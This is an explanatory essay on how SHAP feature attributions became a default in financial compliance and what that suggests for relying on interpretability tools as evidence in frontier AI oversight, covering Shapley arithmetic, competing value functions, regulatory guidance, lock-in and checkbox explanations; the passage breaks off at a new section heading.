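# What SHAP's adoption as a compliance standard suggests for using interpretability as evidence in frontier AI oversight

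## What a SHAP value is and what it could be evidence of

SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) is a method for explaining individual predictions of a machine-learning model. It divides one output, such as a loan applicant's estimated probability of default, among the model's input variables, such as income, age and number of open accounts. The share assigned to a variable is its SHAP value. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced the method along with free software. Banks and insurers adopted it when they had to account for their models' decisions, before anyone had settled what the values show. Developers of the most capable AI systems now cite newer tools for examining a model's internals when they argue that a system is safe. SHAP's history is a precedent for relying on interpretability tools in this way.

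Suppose a bank's model gives a woman a high risk of default, and the bank declines her loan application. She receives a letter naming the variables that counted most against her, such as a missed payment and a high card balance. American lenders must give such reasons. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official commentary on credit denials, *Comment for 1002.9*, requires that they "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". The lender may choose its own method for picking the reasons, within limits, and need not explain how or why a factor hurt her. An old-fashioned scorecard gives points for each factor, so the lender can easily pick the ones where she fell furthest below average. A modern credit model may combine hundreds of small decision trees, and no variable in such a model has points of its own. SHAP assigns points to each variable. It is a post-hoc explanation,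 an account of a model's output that a separate method produces after training.

### Dividing a total among a team

The arithmetic behind SHAP comes from the mathematician Lloyd Shapley, who devised it in the early 1950s for cooperative games, in which several players produce something together and then have to split it. In *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, Shapley (1967) described a player's value as "his expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random".

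*Shapley Values and the Reason for Explanation* (Sheh, 2026), a talk to American insurance regulators, uses the example of three people in a kayak. In an hour, Alice alone covers 5 km, Bob 4 and Carol 6. Alice and Bob together cover 7, Alice and Carol 8, Bob and Carol 7, and all three cover 9. Alice's share of the 9 km is the average distance she adds when the three board one at a time, taken over all six possible boarding orders. She boards first in two orders, adding 5 km each time, and last in two, adding 2 km each time. In the other two she boards second, adding 3 km after Bob or 2 km after Carol. Her average is (5 + 5 + 3 + 2 + 2 + 2) / 6, or about 3.17 km. The same procedure gives Bob 2.17 and Carol 3.67, and the three shares add up to 9.

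In general, let N be the set of n players and v(S) what a subset S of them achieves without the rest. The Shapley value of player i is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

The bracketed term is the amount player i adds to the value of S. The fraction is the share of joining orders in which exactly the members of S come before i.

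Shares under this rule always sum to the total. A player who never adds anything gets zero, interchangeable players get equal shares, and if the team plays two games, each player's shares in the two add up to her share in the combined game. Only this rule has all four properties. Lundberg and Lee used a similar uniqueness theorem to argue that SHAP values are the only right choice within a class of explanation methods.

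### From players to input variables

In SHAP the players are the applicant's values on each input variable, and v(S) is the model's expected output when only the variables in S are known. With everything known, v is the prediction itself, f(x). With nothing known, it is the average prediction, E[f(X)]. The SHAP values therefore sum to the gap between the two:

$$f(x) - E[f(X)] = \phi_1 + \phi_2 + \dots + \phi_n$$

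If the average applicant has a predicted default risk of 10 per cent and our applicant has 34, her SHAP values add up to 24 percentage points. (Lundberg and Lee call this property "local accuracy", which is a slightly unfortunate name, since the total can be exactly right while the split is misleading.)

The kayak really can go out without Carol. A credit model, on the other hand, usually cannot run without an income, so someone has to decide what goes in the blank. That decision fixes v, the value function, and there are two main candidates:

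- The interventional version fills the blanks with values from the data at large, ignoring what is known about the applicant.
- The conditional version, which some papers call observational, fills them only with values from cases that match the applicant on the known variables.

Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP values by the conditional version. Because that version is hard to compute, they approximated it by assuming that the variables are independent, which gives the interventional version. The two versions agree when the variables really are independent, but in lending data they seldom are. If the variables are independent and the model is linear, each SHAP value is the variable's coefficient times the difference between the applicant's value and the average, a formula that a scorecard designer would recognise.

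### One model, two answers

*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) gives about the smallest example in which the two versions differ. It has two variables, x1 and x2, which are always equal in the data: both are 1 half the time and 0 otherwise. The model returns x1 and does not use x2. In our loan case, x1 could record a missed payment, x2 could record residence in a certain district, and an output of 1 could mean "decline". Our applicant is the case (1,1). Her prediction is 1 and the average prediction is 0.5, so there is 0.5 to divide between the two variables.

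| Known variables | v(S), interventional | v(S), conditional |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| x1 only | 1 | 1 |
| x2 only | 0.5 | 1 |
| x1 and x2 | 1 | 1 |

The two versions differ only in the third row, where we know the district (x2) and have to fill in the missed payment (x1). The interventional version draws x1 from everyone, so x1 is 1 half the time and the model's output averages 0.5. The conditional version draws x1 only from people with x2 = 1, all of whom have x1 = 1, so the output is 1.

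With two variables there are two joining orders, and each SHAP value is the average of two additions. Under the interventional version:

- x1 adds 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 when it joins first and 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 when it joins second. Its SHAP value is 0.5.
- x2 adds 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 when it joins first and 1 − 1 = 0 when it joins second. Its SHAP value is 0.

Under the conditional version:

- x1 adds 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 when it joins first and 1 − 1 = 0 when it joins second. Its SHAP value is 0.25.
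- x2 adds 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 when it joins first and 1 − 1 = 0 when it joins second. Its SHAP value is 0.25.

Both pairs sum to 0.5, as they must, but the conditional version gives the district half the credit for a decision the model made without using it.

Janzing and colleagues conclude that the interventional version is the right one, and that researchers who try to improve SHAP by estimating the conditional version more closely are making it worse. The problem they identify also arises outside toy cases. In *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) trained a linear model to predict the progress of diabetes from ten variables. The model ignored seven of them, but the conditional version still gave those seven non-zero values.

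The interventional version has a drawback, though. Consider a second model that returns x2 in place of x1. The two models agree on every applicant who could exist. The conditional version gives both the same explanation, 0.25 and 0.25, because it averages only over cases that occur. The interventional version distinguishes them, but only by running them on inputs such as (0,1), which never occur. That is harmless in this example, but it may not be in a model of real people. Sheh gives the example of a model with age and height among its inputs, where explaining a prediction for a one-year-old means running the model on one-year-olds who are six feet tall. The model has no data on such children, so its output for them is more or less arbitrary.

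*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) argues that the right version depends on the question. The interventional version is "true to the model" and suits someone who wants to know how a particular model behaves. The conditional version is "true to the data" and suits, for instance, a biologist using a model to find the genes behind a disease. This seems correct, but it means that someone who receives a SHAP value without being told which version was used can't tell which question it answers.

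There are also more than two versions. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) describes reasons for credit denial that fill the blanks with values from a reference applicant who passed. With (0,0) as the reference, the worked example gives 1 and 0, since there is now a gap of 1 to divide. Shapley's uniqueness theorem holds only once v is fixed, so Sundararajan and Najmi call it "meaningless" as a defence of any one version. Even when v is fixed, the software estimates it from a sample of background cases, and *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) points out that a different sample can yield a different explanation of the same decision. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes the value function as often the most consequential modelling choice and calls for every paper with Shapley values to name the one it used.

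### Claims that might rest on the number

Suppose the bank has computed SHAP values for our applicant. People could want them to support quite different claims.

1. *The model used these variables.* This is the claim in the applicant's letter, and the American commentary requires it to be true. In the worked example the interventional values support it. The conditional values do not: a letter that named the district would name a factor the model never scored.

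2. *The applicant should change these variables.* Chen and colleagues tested something close to this on data from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lending site. They ranked each applicant's variables by SHAP value, set them one after another to the average, and watched the predicted risk. It fell much faster with the interventional ranking. Still, a ranking is not advice. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026), in *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World*, describe a doctor who sees that age has a SHAP value of −0.22 for a patient of 43 and about zero for patients of 53, and who infers that the model would rate this patient a higher risk if he were older. The rating may in fact go down, since the SHAP values of the other variables can shift with age too. The inference is safe only if the model is additive, a plain sum of one-variable effects, or nearly so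 for patients like this one. For an applicant who wants to know what to do, Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues (2025), in *Managing explanations*, a paper from the Bank for International Settlements, suggest that a counterfactual may serve better: the loan would have gone through with 15 per cent less debt.

3. *The model does not discriminate.* Suppose that everyone in the district belongs to one ethnic group. The interventional version gives the district zero, which is true as a statement about what the model reads and no comfort at all to the residents, every one of whom the model declines. The conditional version gives it 0.25. Sundararajan and Najmi regard such a value as a false alarm, because it suggests that the model is sensitive to a variable it ignores. Chen and colleagues regard the same behaviour as potentially useful, since it can reveal that a model depends on a sensitive variable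 through its correlates. Either way, the number describes one applicant's prediction, and a finding of discrimination needs a comparison of outcomes across groups.

4. *The model is fit for use.* SHAP values sum to the prediction whether the prediction is good or terrible. They can help here indirectly, when an expert sees a large share going to a variable that ought not to matter. As Sheh remarks, an explanation that reflects the model but makes no sense in reality may be a good explanation of a bad model. Whether the model predicts defaults accurately, and will go on doing so next year, is a matter for other tests.

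### Validity, faithfulness and ground truth

"Is SHAP valid?" is therefore an incomplete question, because validity is whether a tool's output supports the particular claim someone bases on it. The interventional SHAP value can be valid for the first claim above but not the third. This idea of validity comes from educational and psychological testing. *Evaluating Evaluation Metrics* (2023) takes it from the test theorist Messick, who held that what needs validating is the inference people draw from a score, not the test itself. Bordt, Raidl and von Luxburg (2024) reach much the same conclusion by a different route in *Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics*. They argue that an explanation is a statistic of a complicated function and, like a mean or a correlation, needs an account of how it relates to the questions people have.

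Faithfulness is the narrower question of whether an explanation matches what the model computes. In the worked example, the values 0.5 and 0 are faithful, but 0.25 and 0.25 are not. A faithful explanation can still fail to support a claim. For example, the district's value of zero is faithful but does not prove fairness.

We could judge faithfulness there only because the model was written on the page, which gave us ground truth, an independently known right answer to score the tool against. Researchers sometimes create ground truth themselves. Chen and colleagues simulated patients' responses to a drug from 40 genes picked at random out of 1,000, then checked how many of the 40 each version of SHAP ranked near the top. The conditional version did better. A bank has no ground truth for its own credit model. If it already knew how much each variable contributed to a decision, it would not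 need SHAP. One limitation that Pérez-Cruz and colleagues say supervisors should understand is that there is no universally accepted metric for whether an explanation is correct or complete.

### The newer tools

Developers of frontier systems, the most capable general-purpose models, now cite tools that work on activations. An activation is the vector of numbers a neural network produces at one layer while it processes one token, which is a word or piece of a word. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few learned directions, called SAE features, which usually carry verbal labels. Circuit tracing produces an attribution graph, a diagram of which internal features influenced which others on one prompt. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on activations to detect a labelled property, such as whether a statement is false. A natural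 language autoencoder is a pair of language models in which one describes an activation in words and the other tries to rebuild the activation from the description.

Outsiders see results from such tools mainly in system cards and safety cases. A system card is a developer's published report on a model's capabilities and safety tests. A safety case sets out the reasoning and evidence behind a developer's claim that a system is safe enough for a particular use.

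Methods for explaining a model's internals resemble SHAP partly in technique. *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2025) shows that methods that credit an output to internal components share basic techniques with those that credit it to input variables, such as removing a part and measuring what changes. As with SHAP, someone who removes a component from a network must decide what to put in its place. Ground truth is scarce here as well. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), a survey of research on models' internal mechanisms, lists as an open problem the field's lack of accepted metrics for whether its explanations are faithful, complete or useful.

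## How SHAP became the default in compliance, and why it stayed

Calling SHAP a compliance standard could mean that a law requires it, that supervisors recommend it, or that firms use it out of habit. The main laws on automated decisions do not mention it. International guidance for insurance supervisors has listed it since 2025 as one option among several. The claim is best supported in the third sense, for which there are survey figures, at least for Britain.

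### Law, guidance and habit

The American, EU and British regimes do not require lenders to compute SHAP values, though some national circular may name the method. The American commentary on credit denials leaves the choice of method to the lender. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions based solely on automated processing, but it dates from 2016, a year before Lundberg and Lee published SHAP. The EU's AI Act of 2024 gives people a right to an explanation of certain high-risk decisions without specifying a technique. British regulators rely on existing frameworks rather than special rules for AI, according to Covington's *UK financial services regulators approach to artificial intelligence in 2026* (2026). In the Bank of England's *Summary of AI roundtables* (2026), most participants saw no need yet for detailed AI rules.

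The next level below the law is guidance on model risk, the risk that a firm loses money or harms customers because a model is wrong or misused. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues reviewed six such documents from Canada, Japan, the United Arab Emirates, Britain and the United States. Only a couple mention explainability explicitly. The others imply it by requiring clear documentation, independent validation and a board that understands the firm's models.

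The *Application Paper on the supervision of artificial intelligence* (2025), from the International Association of Insurance Supervisors (IAIS), which sets principles for national supervisors, is more specific. It asks supervisors to require that insurers can meaningfully explain what their AI systems produce, and suggests several ways to do this. Insurers could deploy only simple systems, or use complex ones only to challenge and fine-tune traditional models. Alternatively, deploying a complex system "could be conditional" on using tools such as Shapley values or LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), a method slightly older than SHAP that fits a simple model to the complex one's behaviour around a single case. The paper says insurers should consider and document the tools' limits, and could choose a simpler model where the risks are high or the tools fall short.

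This is much weaker than a requirement, and Asia Insurance Review's *IAIS releases final version of its application paper* (2025) reports that the IAIS proposed no new standards. Still, a compliance officer looking for something concrete will find a table that matches uses of AI with an "appropriate explainability approach": SHAP values for underwriting, decision trees for claims, and a confidence score with human fallback for a customer-service chatbot. The table also gives a sentence for the insurance customer that attributes her premium to driving history (40% impact), vehicle type (30%) and location (20%).

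Those percentages are calculated from SHAP values, which for a premium are positive or negative amounts of money. Suppose the average premium is £500 and our driver pays £540. The £40 difference is the sum of her SHAP values, which are −£80 for driving history, +£60 for vehicle type, +£40 for location and +£20 for everything else. Dropping the signs and dividing each amount by the total of £200 gives 40, 30, 20 and 10 per cent. The driver can see from these percentages that her record mattered most, but not that it lowered her premium.

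The evidence for habit comes mainly from the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), a survey of 118 firms that the Bank ran with the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA). Three-quarters of the firms used AI, and 81 per cent of those used an explainability method. The most popular methods were feature importance, a general ranking of a model's input variables, at 72 per cent, and SHAP, at 64 per cent. The Bank does not specify whether these shares are of all AI users or only of those using an explainability method. About 57 firms used SHAP in the first case and about 46 in the second, and both figures are more than half of the AI users. The two categories overlap, because averaging the size of SHAP values over many cases produces a ranking of input variables.

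However, the survey counted firms rather than decisions, so a lender that ran SHAP once on a marketing model counts the same as one that runs it on every declined mortgage. Firms also rated 62 per cent of their AI uses as low in materiality.

The figure is also becoming outdated. The Bank and the FCA published a further survey of 196 firms on 26 October 2026. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) reports that 86 per cent used AI and that generative AI made up 56 per cent of all reported systems. In 2024, foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind most generative AI, made up 17 per cent. The categories differ, and the regulators caution against direct comparison because the respondents and the scope changed, but the mix of systems has clearly changed. SHAP suits a model with a fixed list of input variables, such as a credit-scoring model, but a chatbot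 has no such list in any useful sense. The Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) record that, for generative AI, a working group started from outcomes, such as whether people can understand how a system reaches decisions.

### From an open duty to a usual answer

A firm cannot know in advance when an explanation is good enough under any of these duties. Explainability is the top AI issue that financial firms raise with their supervisors, according to an industry survey that Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite. In the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026), 56 per cent of regulators also named opacity and lack of explainability as a top risk. The pressure is greatest on the least transparent models, because guidance on model risk calls for more frequent and intensive checks when a model is complex and its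 use is important.

A lender in this position usually has a model already and would like to keep it. SHAP was a free program that worked on the existing model and returned one number per input variable, which is the form a list of reasons needs. Speed also mattered, because the formula for a Shapley value runs over every subset of the variables, and 30 variables have more than a billion subsets. In 2018 Lundberg, Erion and Lee published an algorithm for models that combine many decision trees. Its running time depends on the number and size of the trees, not on the number of subsets. Many firms had models of this kind. Gradient boosting, which builds such a model by adding small trees one after another, accounted for 32 per cent of all AI uses in the Bank of England's 2024 survey, far ahead of any other type.

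Worked examples and training came next. *Financial Risk Management and Explainable, Trustworthy, Responsible AI* (Fritz-Morgenthal, Hein and Papenbrock, 2022) gives an example. Several supervisors and central banks had voiced concern about models that nobody could explain. FIN-TECH, an EU-funded training programme that brought together supervisors, universities and financial technology firms, saw this as an obstacle to the use of AI and set out to produce "standard use cases on explainable AI". Its best-rated case used SHAP on credit risk, and the programme presented it at a series of workshops with supervisors, central banks and firms across Europe.

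Fritz-Morgenthal and colleagues present the case as a model used for credit risk management at an unnamed major European insurance group. The workflow starts with a trained model that predicts whether each loan will default. SHAP then calculates how much each input contributed to the prediction, and these contributions are added to the loan's data. A clustering algorithm groups loans with similar contributions, and analysts explore the groups on dashboards. If the model predicts default for about half of a group and repayment for the rest, the analysts look more closely, because the borrowers may be borderline or the model may have a bug. FIN-TECH's own data set was small, so a team rebuilt the workflow on graphics processors and ran it on mortgage data from Fannie Mae, the American housing-finance company.

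This is thin evidence about the insurer. The detailed example is a demonstration from a training programme that uses someone else's loans and gives no figures comparing SHAP with another method. Fritz-Morgenthal worked at the consultancy Bain, Hein at Ernst & Young and Papenbrock at NVIDIA, which makes graphics processors, so their employers stood to gain from firms adopting such systems. However, they call SHAP "a compensation for missing transparency" and point out that it adds another model to the workflow, with its own risks and costs.

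The case is better evidence of how SHAP spread. The FIN-TECH example drew on a default model that Bank of England staff had published in 2019, and Fritz-Morgenthal and colleagues list supervisory attention, including the Bank's publications, among the reasons SHAP became a standard approach. Central bank researchers were therefore involved from early on, well before any guidance named it.

By 2024 professional bodies were presenting SHAP to managers. The Actuarial Association of Europe's *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for C-Level Executives in Insurance* (2024) offered insurance executives a toolbox that included SHAP and LIME, and presented such tools as helpful for complying with the AI Act and the GDPR. A year later the IAIS called SHAP and LIME state-of-the-art. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues then cited the British survey as evidence of SHAP's popularity and repeated the IAIS's sample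 sentence about the premium to illustrate what SHAP can do. A Swiss legal commentary on their paper, CDBF's *Explainability of an AI system*, warns banks that the techniques can be unstable and inaccurate, but also recommends an independent review "including SHAP/LIME tests", along with staff training and a mock audit. None of these documents makes SHAP compulsory, but a bank that follows the commentary's recommendations will use it.

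### How a lead can sustain itself

The economist W. Brian Arthur offered a model of how a choice like this can harden in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989). He assumed that a technology becomes more useful to each adopter as more others adopt it. Suppose that methods A and B have merits *a* and *b* in the eyes of a particular firm, that n_A and n_B firms already use them, and that each existing user adds an amount *r* to a method's usefulness. The firm then chooses A if

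$$a + r\,n_A > b + r\,n_B, \quad\text{or equivalently}\quad n_A - n_B > \frac{b-a}{r}$$

Suppose half of all firms think SHAP is better than a rival method by 2 points, half think the rival is better by 2 points, and each existing user of a method adds 0.1 points to its value. As long as neither method leads by more than 20 users, every firm chooses the one it thinks is better. Once SHAP leads by more than 20, the firms that prefer the rival choose SHAP too, and from then on its lead can only grow. Arthur showed that if the two kinds of firm arrive in random order, one method is certain to pass this threshold eventually, and which one does depends on which firms happen to arrive early.

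Paul David's *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (1985) described a similar pattern with the typewriter keyboard. Typists learned the QWERTY layout because offices had QWERTY machines, and offices bought them because typists knew the layout. David also stressed that skills are costly to replace.

Tool lock-in here means continuing to use a tool because of past investment and shared habit, even when its merits no longer justify it. Several features of compliance work could produce it, including paperwork. A bank's file on an approved credit model may contain SHAP charts, a validator's comments on them and the rules for turning them into reasons for applicants. Fritz-Morgenthal and colleagues observe that the effort of approval limits how often a bank can change a regulated model. If SHAP counts as a model in the workflow, replacing it probably means repeating some of that effort. This is a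 switching cost rather than one of Arthur's increasing returns, because it would exist even if no other bank used SHAP.

Comparability is closer to what Arthur had in mind. A risk committee that has read SHAP charts for ten models can read the eleventh with little help, and an analyst who changes employers keeps the skill. Fritz-Morgenthal and colleagues praise SHAP as a consistent language for describing models, and they believe most relevant staff could learn it with enough training.

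Suppliers may add to the effect. According to DIGIT, outside suppliers provided 39 per cent of the AI systems in the 2026 British survey, and 53 per cent of those that firms classed as highly material. A bank that buys a model will often take whatever explanation comes with it, and a supplier has good reason to offer the one most customers already know. Examiners' familiarity with SHAP matters too. A supervisor who has attended a workshop on SHAP will probably have fewer basic questions about a SHAP chart than about an unfamiliar method, and a compliance department may value that more than a modest gain in accuracy.

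All of this is plausible, but it only shows that lock-in could have happened. To show that it did, someone would need to know how much it costs firms to switch and what they would choose if switching were free.

### The simpler explanation

Perhaps SHAP stayed because it was the best tool available. It works on any model, explains both single cases and overall patterns, and doesn't require changing the model. LIME appeared earlier, in 2016, and rankings of input variables are older still, so SHAP had to win users from established methods. An early lead can't explain how it won them, but its fast algorithm for the most popular type of model might.

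The 2024 survey gives this account some further support, since more than half of the firms used three or more explainability methods. A firm that already uses three can presumably try a fourth, so strong lock-in seems unlikely. Weaker lock-in is still possible, because a data science team can easily try a new method, but replacing the one in the validation file may be much harder.

Even the keyboard story is disputed. In *The Fable of the Keys* (1990), the economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis argued that there was poor evidence that the rival Dvorak layout was better. If they are right, QWERTY, the most famous example of lock-in to an inferior technology, may just be a good product that kept its market. A claim that firms are locked in to SHAP also requires a better alternative that they passed over, and there are two serious candidates.

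### What the alternatives cost

The first candidate is to use a model that needs no separate explanation. Decision trees qualify if they are small. So do generalised additive models, in which the prediction is a sum of one curve per input variable:

$$f(x) = c + f_1(x_1) + f_2(x_2) + \dots + f_n(x_n)$$

Here the contribution of income to our loan applicant's score is the height of the income curve at her income, less its average height over all applicants. This equals her interventional SHAP value for income, but the bank can read it straight off the model. Fritz-Morgenthal and colleagues list newer models of this general kind. Explainable boosting machines learn the curves by gradient boosting. Monotonic gradient boosting keeps the many trees but forces chosen relationships to run in one direction, so that, for example, more debt never lowers the predicted risk. (That makes the model easier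 to reason about, but it still doesn't give each variable points of its own.)

The usual objection to simple models is that they are less accurate, which can be expensive. On a loan book of £1 billion, a rise of 0.1 percentage points in the annual loss rate costs £1 million a year. Experts disagree about how much accuracy a bank would lose. Fritz-Morgenthal and colleagues say that simple models, which are often linear, miss complex relationships in the data, though they allow that newer ones may do better. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that complex models often have no significant advantage on structured data with meaningful variables, which describes most credit data. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues report the European Banking Authority's view that there is a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability, but also cite a 2025 proposal to improve both by constraining a model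 during training. A bank can settle the question for its own portfolio by fitting both kinds of model and comparing their errors on later loans.

Besides any effect on accuracy, switching to an interpretable model requires a bank to build, validate and approve a replacement, whereas SHAP can be applied to the model it already has. A bank that licenses its model from a supplier may not be able to switch. Interpretable models can also be hard to read. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite research suggesting that people can follow only about seven rules at once, so an additive model with 200 curves is transparent mainly to a specialist with time to study it.

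Counterfactual explanations, the other candidate, leave the existing model in place. A counterfactual is the smallest change in an applicant's data that would change the decision. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues quote an example in which an applicant with an income of £30,000 learns that £45,000 would have secured the loan.

This method requires a search for every applicant and some awkward choices about what the search may do. Someone has to pick a scale to determine, for example, whether £15,000 more income is a smaller change than 15 per cent less debt. Someone must also decide which variables may change. If the search covers only things our applicant can alter, it will leave out the payment she missed last year, although that may be the sort of factor an American lender has to disclose. The lender would then need a second method for the letter.

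Counterfactuals also bring back the problem of impossible cases. In the earlier two-variable model, the declined applicant is (1,1), with a missed payment and an address in the district. The smallest change that reverses the decision is to (0,1), which removes only the missed payment, so the explanation correctly omits the district. But (0,1) never occurs in the data. If the bank allows only realistic cases, the nearest acceptable one is (0,0), and the explanation also includes the district. The bank faced the same choice with SHAP when it decided how to fill in unknown values.

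| Method | What happens to the existing model | Main cost | Choices that can change the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | It stays | Computation, and checks on a second model | How to fill in unknown values |
| Interpretable model | The firm replaces it | Rebuilding and approval, possibly some accuracy | Which average or reference case to compare with |
| Counterfactual | It stays | A search for each applicant | How to measure distance, which variables may change, which cases count as realistic |

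SHAP has an advantage for a firm that already runs a complex model and needs a list of reasons. The advantage is smaller for a firm building its first model, because that firm has to pay for development and approval whichever model it chooses.

### Telling lock-in from merit

This difference suggests a test using new lenders, which have no existing paperwork to protect. Paperwork is probably not what keeps SHAP in place if new lenders choose it as often as established banks do for similar models, but it probably is if they mostly build additive models. The test would miss the influence of examiners, since new lenders face the same supervisors as everyone else. Comparing countries could reveal that influence, because some national supervisors will presumably take up the IAIS's suggestion about Shapley values and others will not. If insurers move towards SHAP only in the countries that adopt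 the suggestion, and their models have not changed, official approval explains the shift.

Comparing how often firms use SHAP for internal debugging and for compliance would also help explain why it stayed. A data scientist looking for a bug wants a method that finds it, and has little reason to care what an examiner would recognise. If SHAP is as common in debugging as in compliance files, that would be evidence that firms keep it because it works well. If it is much less common in debugging, habit or supervisors' expectations are more likely explanations.

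The most direct evidence would come from testing SHAP and its rivals on models researchers already understand, with a separate score for each claim a firm has to support. If SHAP scored best at identifying the reasons for a denial letter, lock-in would not be needed to explain its continued use for that purpose. If it scored clearly worse than a rival and firms kept using it anyway, the merit account would be harder to defend. Firms' response to the mathematical criticisms of SHAP is a rough version of this test, although a firm may keep a tool with known flaws because the alternatives also have flaws.

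The 2024 survey cannot settle this because it reports a single share for SHAP across all firms, without separating old models from new ones or compliance from debugging. On current evidence, merit is the better explanation for how SHAP overtook LIME, but it is unclear whether merit also explains why SHAP stayed. The Bank of England and the FCA could learn a good deal by asking firms in their next survey which method they use in documents for their supervisor and which they use to diagnose problems with a model.

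## How an explanation duty turns into a checkbox

A SHAP chart in a bank's compliance file looks the same whether or not anyone has tested it. If the chart satisfies the bank's duty to explain just by being in the file, it is a checkbox explanation. This can happen without bad faith, because a rule requires reasons, a tool produces some every time, and the people who read them have no independent answer to compare them with.

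### From the rule to the file

The American rule on credit denials excludes some empty answers by requiring lenders to give specific reasons. Chung, Chung and colleagues (2024) point out in *False Sense of Security in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* that a lender may not simply write that an applicant fell short of its internal standards or failed to reach a qualifying score. The bank in our example therefore needs named variables, so it runs SHAP on the applicant's case.

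SHAP gives every input variable a number for any applicant and any model, even one that has learned nothing useful. Software ranks the numbers, and a template turns the top few into sentences. *Trade-offs in Financial AI* (Evite, Svetlova and Bucur, 2026) reports that some institutions are also experimenting with language models that rewrite SHAP values as prose for call-centre and compliance staff. The prose may be easier to read than the raw values, but rewriting adds another step where a plausible account can differ from what the model computed.

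The file then goes to a reviewer, who can confirm that the letter matches the chart and that the reasons sound sensible. Neither check shows that the reasons are right. Sheh distinguishes explanations that try to reflect the real decision process from "post-hoc rationalizations", which only have to be consistent with the system's observed behaviour. SHAP falls in the second group. Someone explaining why they ordered a pizza for a friend might say that it was on special, that the friend enjoyed one yesterday, or that the friend had pasta yesterday and might like a change. All three answers are consistent with the order, and Sheh warns that an outsider usually can't tell a real reason from a merely consistent one.

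Commercial pressure doesn't correct for this, because staff can find an explanation easy to understand and defend even when it isn't faithful to the model. Evite and her co-authors interviewed 20 finance professionals in 2025 and found that ease of understanding largely determined whether staff trusted an AI tool, used it and felt able to defend it.

### Why the output looks complete

Our applicant's SHAP values have to add up to 24 percentage points. Suppose SHAP gives 12 points to a missed payment, 8 to the card balance, 6 to a short credit history and −2 to income. A different value function might give them 5, 14, 1 and 4. Both splits add up to 24, but the top reason in the letter changes from the missed payment to the card balance.

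The exact total may well reassure a reviewer, and checking it does catch some mistakes, since a mismatch points to a bug or a rough approximation. But four numbers picked at random would also pass if someone adjusted the last one to make up the difference. A trial balance in bookkeeping has the same limit, because it can show that debits equal credits but not that any entry is true.

SHAP explanations may reveal little about the model behind them. In *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) trained a classifier on breast cancer data to 96 per cent accuracy, then trained the same classifier on random labels, which left it nothing real to learn. The two sets of SHAP explanations were hard to tell apart.

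### What a reader can do with 40, 30 and 20

The IAIS's sample sentence about driving history (40%), vehicle type (30%) and location (20%) has the same finished look. With an average premium of £500, all three of these drivers would receive it:

| | Driving history | Vehicle type | Location | Everything else | Premium |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driver A | +£80 | +£60 | +£40 | +£20 | £700 |
| Driver B | −£80 | +£60 | +£40 | +£20 | £540 |
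| Driver C | −£80 | −£60 | −£40 | −£20 | £300 |

Driver A pays more than twice as much as driver C and gets the same explanation. None of the drivers can tell from it whether their price is right, or how much they would save with a different car.

The sentence does have one practical use. A customer who reads it knows to check her driving history for mistakes, such as someone else's accident recorded against her name. The IAIS says customers should be able to correct their data and ask for a human to step in, and the sentence could prompt her to do both.

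An examiner needs more than the explanation, and the IAIS expects insurers to provide it, including how they collected the data and why they made their technical choices. If she can also run the model, she can recompute the SHAP values, though a match only proves that the insurer copied them correctly. To find out how much driving history affects prices, she would change it in test cases and see what happens to the premium, which she could do without reading the explanation. The IAIS also advises insurers to document the tools' limits, but an insurer could do that by pasting the same paragraph into every file.

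### Data scientists and scrambled charts

Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Interpretability*, tested whether data scientists would notice when an explanation was wrong. They first gave 11 people at a large technology company some census data, a model that predicted who earned more than $50,000, and charts from either SHAP or a generalised additive model. The data contained deliberate flaws. For example, the researchers had replaced the ages of 10 per cent of the high earners with 38, the average, so that being 38 seemed to raise income sharply.

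Participants identified 2.5 of six issues on average, even though the researchers gave credit for any expression of confusion or suspicion. I would discount even that score, because participants could spot two of the issues with little help from the charts. Ten people recognised that a model trained on 1994 data might not work today, and eight recognised that 20 misclassified cases were too few to show how to improve it. The other four issues were problems in the data, and on those the group scored 11 out of a possible 44.

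They were still confident, rating their understanding of the charts at 5.6 out of 7. One said of the spike at 38, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." This person was using the additive model, so the problem is not limited to SHAP. A SHAP user reasoned that a publicly available tool must be doing something right, and reasoning like this makes wide adoption weaker evidence of validity.

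The researchers then surveyed 197 data scientists. About half saw charts with the variable names swapped so that the least important appeared at the top. The swap lowered their confidence in the model, but they rated it about as ready for deployment as the other participants did, and rated the explanations about as reasonable. Only 5.6 per cent of participants could accurately say what the score on a single-case chart meant.

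This was a paid online exercise, and a bank's validator has more time and more at stake. Participants with more machine-learning experience also gave lower deployment ratings, which is encouraging. Still, trained readers in the survey saw explanations that were known to be wrong, and most did not object.

### When two methods disagree

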